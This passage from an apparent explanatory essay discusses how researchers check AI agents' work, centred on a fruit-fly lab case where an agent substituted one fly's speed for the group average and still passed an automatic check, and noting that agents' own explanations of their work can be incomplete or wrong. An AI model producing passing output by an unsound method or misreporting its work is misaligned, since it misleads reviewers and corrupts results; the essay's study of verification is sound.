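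In everyday work, people often rely on less than this. In interviews with developers, Dhanorkar and Passi found shortcuts such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. In a survey of researchers who program with AI, *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that 52.8% of respondents' accounts described running the code, while only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. Running a program reveals crashes but can miss defects that don't stop it from running.

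### One fly in place of the group

The programmers had written requirements to test against, but in research the requirements may include unwritten methods that people in the field take for granted. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents do ordinary research tasks. Their account covers a few cases from one team and gives no error rates, but it describes in detail how experts find mistakes in finished work.

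In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory's method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent's results fell within the accepted margin of error, so an automatic check of the output would have passed them. When the team checked how the agent had produced them, they found that it had used data from a single fly to represent the whole group.

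Suppose three flies move at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres per second. Their average speed is 10, the same as the second fly's speed. An agent that reports only that fly's speed gets the right answer, but its method will fail on another recording if the fly it picks is the fastest. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the reviewer is approving. The number is acceptable for this recording, but the analysis is unsuitable for reuse or for publication as an average across flies.

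Passi and Singh advise against asking the agent to explain afterwards what it did, because such accounts can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They recommend interfaces that let a person click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. That would have made the substitution easier to find. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display with links of this kind, and people caught no more errors with it. A link takes the reviewer to the right step, but the reviewer still has to know that the method includes averaging each fly separately.

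The laboratory's lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, also used a quicker check on another task, which was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. Before looking at any labels, Ryo plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something went wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes a few seconds and relies on a fact about flies rather than on the agent's account of its own work.

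Even a good plot doesn't show every error. Ryo described what can happen when an agent moves data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. If the agent doesn't adjust for the difference, every label shifts by one video frame, but the code runs, the legs still alternate and the graph looks normal. A reviewer who knows about this risk can compare a few labels with the matching video frames.
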